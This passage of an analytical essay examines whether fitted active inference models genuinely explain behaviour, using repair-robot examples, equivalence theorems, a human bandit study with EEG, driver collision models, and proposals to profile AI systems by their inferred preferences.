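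This works in general because, without an information term, the one-step advantage of reading over waiting changes linearly as the belief moves from A to B. Its value when A and B are equally likely must therefore be the average of its values at the two extremes. So a robot with fixed preferences and no information term can't favour reading when it is unsure and waiting when it is fairly sure of either A or B.

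However, a reward maximiser that plans the repair can. It reads because reading improves the repair, and it gains less from reading when it is already fairly sure. The table shows how far reading leads, in nats, for all three robots.

| Situation | Curious, scores one step | Likes gauges, scores one step | Reward maximiser, plans the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults equally likely | +0.288 | +0.288 | +0.447 |
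| Fault in A with probability 0.9 | −0.080 | +0.288 | −0.235 |
| Faults equally likely, same repair for both | +0.288 | +0.288 | −0.405 |

Only the last row separates curiosity from foresight, because the information there is useless. A tester who never offers useless information could mistake a purely practical robot for a curious one.

### Some model always fits

Two general results make it unsurprising when an active inference model fits someone's behaviour.

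The first comes from Da Costa and colleagues. Their equation for "precise" agents treats the probabilities of what actually happens to an agent as its preferences. From this they conclude that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. They assume that the agent and its surroundings evolve together as a random process, that the possible histories are countable, and that outside events fix everything the agent senses and does.

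They also give an example of the reverse translation. In their T-maze, one arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000, while the middle and the cue's location pay nothing. The active inference agent visits the cue first. They compare it with a reward maximiser that looks only at the next payoff and so has no reason to prefer any location. If the designer changes the middle to −$1 and the loss to −$1,001, the expected payoffs become −$1 for staying, −$0.50 for either arm and zero for the cue. The reward maximiser then makes the same choices as the active inference agent.

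Da Costa and colleagues advise against designing agents in this way because nothing determines whether the loss should be −$1,001 or −$1,005, and the difference could matter in a complex task. That is a good argument for a designer, but it doesn't help an observer who has only seen an agent visit the cue and wants to know which objective led to the visit.

The second result is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Under the theorem's conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some set of starting beliefs, or is a limit of such rules.

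Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, cite the theorem to defend fitting active inference models to people. They state it more broadly, saying that any pair of behavioural data and reward function can be described as ideal Bayesian decision-making with some prior beliefs. They regard this as a strength because fitting can then reveal which priors a person brought to the task.

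But the priors that a researcher infers depend on the reward function they assume. Suppose a robot repairs part B without reading anything. If both repairs are worth the same, the robot must believe that B is more likely to be faulty. If fixing a fault in B is worth twice as much, it would make the same repair as long as it believed the probability of a fault in B was above one third. The researcher can't tell from the repair alone which assumption is right.

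Neither result makes an explanation unique. Da Costa and colleagues show that a suitable model exists, and the theorem shows that suitable priors exist once the rewards are fixed. The theorem also covers Bayesian decision makers with no information term, so it gives active inference no advantage over them. A fit is informative only when the model could have failed to fit, for example because it has few parameters and they must stay the same across situations.

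### A bandit task with brain recordings

Zhang and colleagues tested such a model on 25 people, who each played 120 rounds of an apple-collecting game. The game was a bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. A safe path always gave 6 apples. A risky path gave between 0 and 12, depending on a context that changed at random in every round. Before choosing, participants could give a ranger one apple to learn the context, although in some rounds they couldn't ask.

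The researchers fitted three models to each person's choices. The active inference model had five free parameters, including separate weights on reward, information about the context and information about the payoff probabilities. A model-free reinforcement learning model, which learns the value of each option directly, had two free parameters. A model-based one, which also learns how the payoffs arise, had three.

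The active inference model had the best BIC, despite the penalty for its extra parameters. If each round counts as one observation, its log-likelihood had to be 7.2 nats higher than the two-parameter model's to match that model's BIC. When the researchers simulated data from each of the three models and fitted all three to it, the model that had generated the data fitted best, so the comparison can distinguish between them.

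It may not show that people minimise G. Participants asked the ranger far more often than not, but a person who cared only about apples would also ask, once they knew the payoffs. The probabilities in the paper imply that the risky path gives 9.6 apples on average in the good context and 2.4 in the poor one. Someone who never asks therefore averages 6 apples a round whichever path they take. Someone who asks and then picks the better path averages 7.8, or 6.8 after the ranger's fee.

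The researchers' simulations fit this reading. An agent with no weight on information mostly didn't ask at first, but it learned to ask by chance and ended up with the best strategy. The evidence for curiosity must therefore come mainly from early rounds, before anyone could know that asking was worthwhile. Neither rival model had a weight on information, so the comparison supports the claim that people seek information early on, but it can't show that they value information in the way G specifies.

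A reviewer raised this problem with an earlier version, *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making* (2024), and asked for a much wider comparison. Zhang and colleagues added the model-based alternative and conceded that one could design a better reinforcement learning model with a similar exploration strategy. Nobody has yet compared such a model with theirs on these data.

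The free weights also make the fitted model differ from plain G, where each term has a weight of 1. If someone's best-fitting weights were very unequal, the model would describe their choices well, but they wouldn't be minimising expected free energy as usually defined.

Late in the game, participants still sometimes took the risky path in the poor context, at an average loss of 3.6 apples. These choices look the most like curiosity, but the fitted model's curiosity terms failed to predict them. Zhang and colleagues say in one passage that participants recognised the path's epistemic value. In another, they note the model's failure and suggest that people may have forgotten the payoffs and wanted to estimate them again.

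### What the brain recordings add

Brain activity that tracked the terms of G would be some evidence that people compute them. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes, estimated which parts of the brain the signals came from, and tested whether activity in each part rose or fell with the terms of each person's fitted model.

G correlated with activity in the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, while people decided whether to ask, and with activity in part of the middle frontal gyrus while they chose a path. The value of information about the context correlated with activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, and the value of information about the payoffs correlated with activity in another part of the middle frontal gyrus.

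However, reward is part of G, so an area that tracks reward alone will also correlate with G. In the area of the middle frontal gyrus that the paper highlights for G, the average test statistic had a magnitude of 4.82 for G and 4.65 for reward alone. Zhang and colleagues take the generally stronger correlations with G as a sign that it better represents the value the brain uses to guide actions. Such a small difference is weak support for that, and a reviewer pointed out that the researchers had tested no other model against the recordings.

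The locations are uncertain too. In the August 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues did not correct for the very large number of tests. They applied a correction after a reviewer objected, and the significant regions changed. In the February 2025 version, they acknowledged that the results were therefore "somewhat unstable" and suggested that noisy recordings or the use of an average head shape might be the cause.

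Even a stable correlation wouldn't show whether changing the brain activity would change a person's choices. The Sokoban researchers could add a pattern to a network's internal values and see it take another route, but scalp recordings only measure activity. Another reviewer of the apple study wrote that regions sensitive to these quantities are candidates for further investigation, and that their sensitivity doesn't show what role they play.

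### Why "ambiguity and risk" became "novelty and variability"

The change of title corrected a mistake in the labels. The 2024 version called one information term "the value of reducing ambiguity" and the other "the value of avoiding risk". A reviewer explained that both terms measured expected information gain, one about the model's parameters and the other about hidden states. Active inference researchers usually call these novelty and salience. Risk and ambiguity are terms in the other way of splitting G, where risk includes the agent's preferences.

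Zhang and colleagues accordingly replaced "ambiguity" with "novelty" and "risk" with "variability" in the rest of the article, but left the formula unchanged. From the same term, a reader of the 2024 version could have concluded that people asked the ranger in order to avoid risk, and a reader of the 2025 version that they asked in order to reduce variability.

The new label isn't ideal either. The paper defines variability as the inherent uncertainty of a stable environment, but the term measures uncertainty that asking removes. Asking the ranger does reduce the variance of the risky path's payoff, from 24.3 to 11.3, but the inherent part is the remaining 11.3, which no question can reduce. "Information about the context" would pass the label test more easily.

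### Explaining how people drive

Drivers also have to balance progress against uncertainty. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) models this with pragmatic and epistemic value. Its simulated driver considers many possible sequences of actions over the next four seconds and favours those with the lowest G. Pragmatic value rewards preferred outcomes, such as a speed near the limit, and epistemic value rewards actions that should provide information, such as whether a pedestrian is behind a parked vehicle.

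They simulated driving past an object that blocks the view and glancing back and forth between the road and a phone. In both cases, they report, minimising G produces human-like behaviour. They also point out that a single action can have both kinds of value. Moving forward brings the driver closer to the destination and gives a better view, so an observer who sees a car creep forward can't tell from the movement alone which value mattered more.

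Older theories explain some of the same behaviour. Engström and colleagues describe experiments in which John Senders and colleagues gave drivers a helmet with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. People drove more slowly when the visor stayed shut for longer. When they could open it themselves, they opened it sooner at higher speeds. Senders and colleagues proposed that uncertainty builds up while drivers can't see, and that drivers act to limit it. To show that G explains glances better than this theory does, researchers would need a situation where the two predict different glances.

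Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested a successor to this model more stringently. They hand-tuned its parameters to match human behaviour in two emergencies, one where the car in front brakes suddenly and one where an oncoming car cuts across the driver's path. They then used the same parameter values for a third emergency, where a car fails to give way at a junction.

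The model reproduced much of what people do, including when they respond and whether they brake or swerve. In one simulation at 15 metres per second, with a gap of 1.5 seconds to the car ahead, it avoided a collision by braking alone. At 25 metres per second, with a gap of one second, it braked and steered. The test on the third emergency involved some adjustment, because the researchers specified separately for each situation which traffic rules the driver expects others to follow.

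The success of this model gives little support to splitting G into pragmatic and epistemic value. Schumann and colleagues expected pragmatic value to drive most of the behaviour, since a driver in an emergency can do little to reduce uncertainty, especially as the other vehicle in their model doesn't react to the driver. Much of the timing comes from parts of the model outside these two values. The simulated driver can't detect an approaching object until its image grows fast enough, makes a completely new plan only after enough evidence has built up against the current one, and needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals. Saying that the driver braked late because the evidence had not yet reached the threshold would therefore describe the model better than any statement about curiosity and goals.

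### When a fitted model explains a choice

Supporters of fitted models can reply that science often explains things with models whose parts nobody has observed directly. If a model fitted in one situation predicts what people do in another, it has captured something about them that a summary of their choices would miss. This is a good defence, and Schumann and colleagues' third emergency is the kind of evidence that supports it. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, compared their models on the same choices they had used to fit them.

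Researchers can also use fitted models to choose their next experiment. With the two repair robots, further trials would not help if the robot believes each part is equally likely to be faulty. If it is 90% sure that the fault is in part A, the tester needs about 180 choices. If the tester first tells the robot where the fault is, the gauge offers no information, and about 50 choices are enough.

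Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, built a system that calculates expected free energy (G) for each possible next question or treatment and gives the participant the best one. In experiments with 200 people, it needed 30–40% fewer trials to measure a person's ability, and it identified the best of several treatments up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. Because the program computes G, the terms of G can faithfully explain why it asked a particular question. They don't explain the participant's answer, and the method doesn't depend on people minimising expected free energy.

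Researchers therefore have to show in stages that a fitted term explains a person's choices. If the model predicts choices in new situations, and predicts them less well without its epistemic value term, then a researcher can say that the person's choices depend on the available information in the way the term describes. This is enough to answer many contrastive questions, such as why someone asked the ranger in round 3 but not in a round where they already knew the context. The model should also outperform serious rivals, including a reward maximiser that plans ahead and a model with a simple bonus for untried options.

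The further claim that the person mentally weighed information against reward needs evidence about the process. A researcher might look for a brain signal that changes with the information term when reward is held constant, then disrupt it and see whether the person stops asking for information. Without such evidence, the researcher can say only that the person acted as if they weighed the two.

### Profiling AI systems

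Wilson and colleagues argue that active inference makes an agent's actions traceable to its beliefs and preferences. They also propose using it to profile other AI systems, "active inference-based or otherwise". They take the idea from computational psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces the symptoms of a disorder and then look for the parameters responsible. Wilson and colleagues say this assumes the model is a biologically plausible map of what generates the symptoms. They give no comparable reason to think that active inference maps what happens inside a neural network trained in some other way.

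Their demonstration uses only their T-maze agent, whose beliefs they set by hand, so it doesn't test the proposal on such a system. They judge the agent's agency by its empowerment, or control over what it observes next, and class it as intermediate at the start and high after the agent has visited the cue.

These classes depend on how the modeller describes the maze. Wilson and colleagues note that in pymdp's version, the agent's position, the reward and the cue combine into 24 possible observations, and the agent's measured control is already at the maximum before it moves. They wrote a simpler version partly to avoid this. Anyone measuring an outside system would first have to decide what counts as an observation, and a different decision could put the same system in another class.

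A wrong profile could also lead to the wrong safeguard. Wilson and colleagues suggest that governance of agents with high agency should work through their preferences and world models rather than external limits. Suppose an operator wants an unknown repair robot to stop wasting time reading gauges. If a fitted model has labelled the robot curious, the operator might tell it where the fault is. A curious robot would then stop reading the gauges, but a robot that likes gauges would continue.

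An AI system is easier to test than a person. An operator can run the same system thousands of times from the same starting point, making the information useful in some runs and useless in others, and can check the fitted model's predictions on new tasks. If the predictions are accurate, the operator could report that the system acts as if it would give up a certain amount of reward for a certain amount of information in tasks of that kind. The operator could say that the system contains such a value only after finding it in the network and changing it, as the Sokoban researchers did with the agent's planned route.
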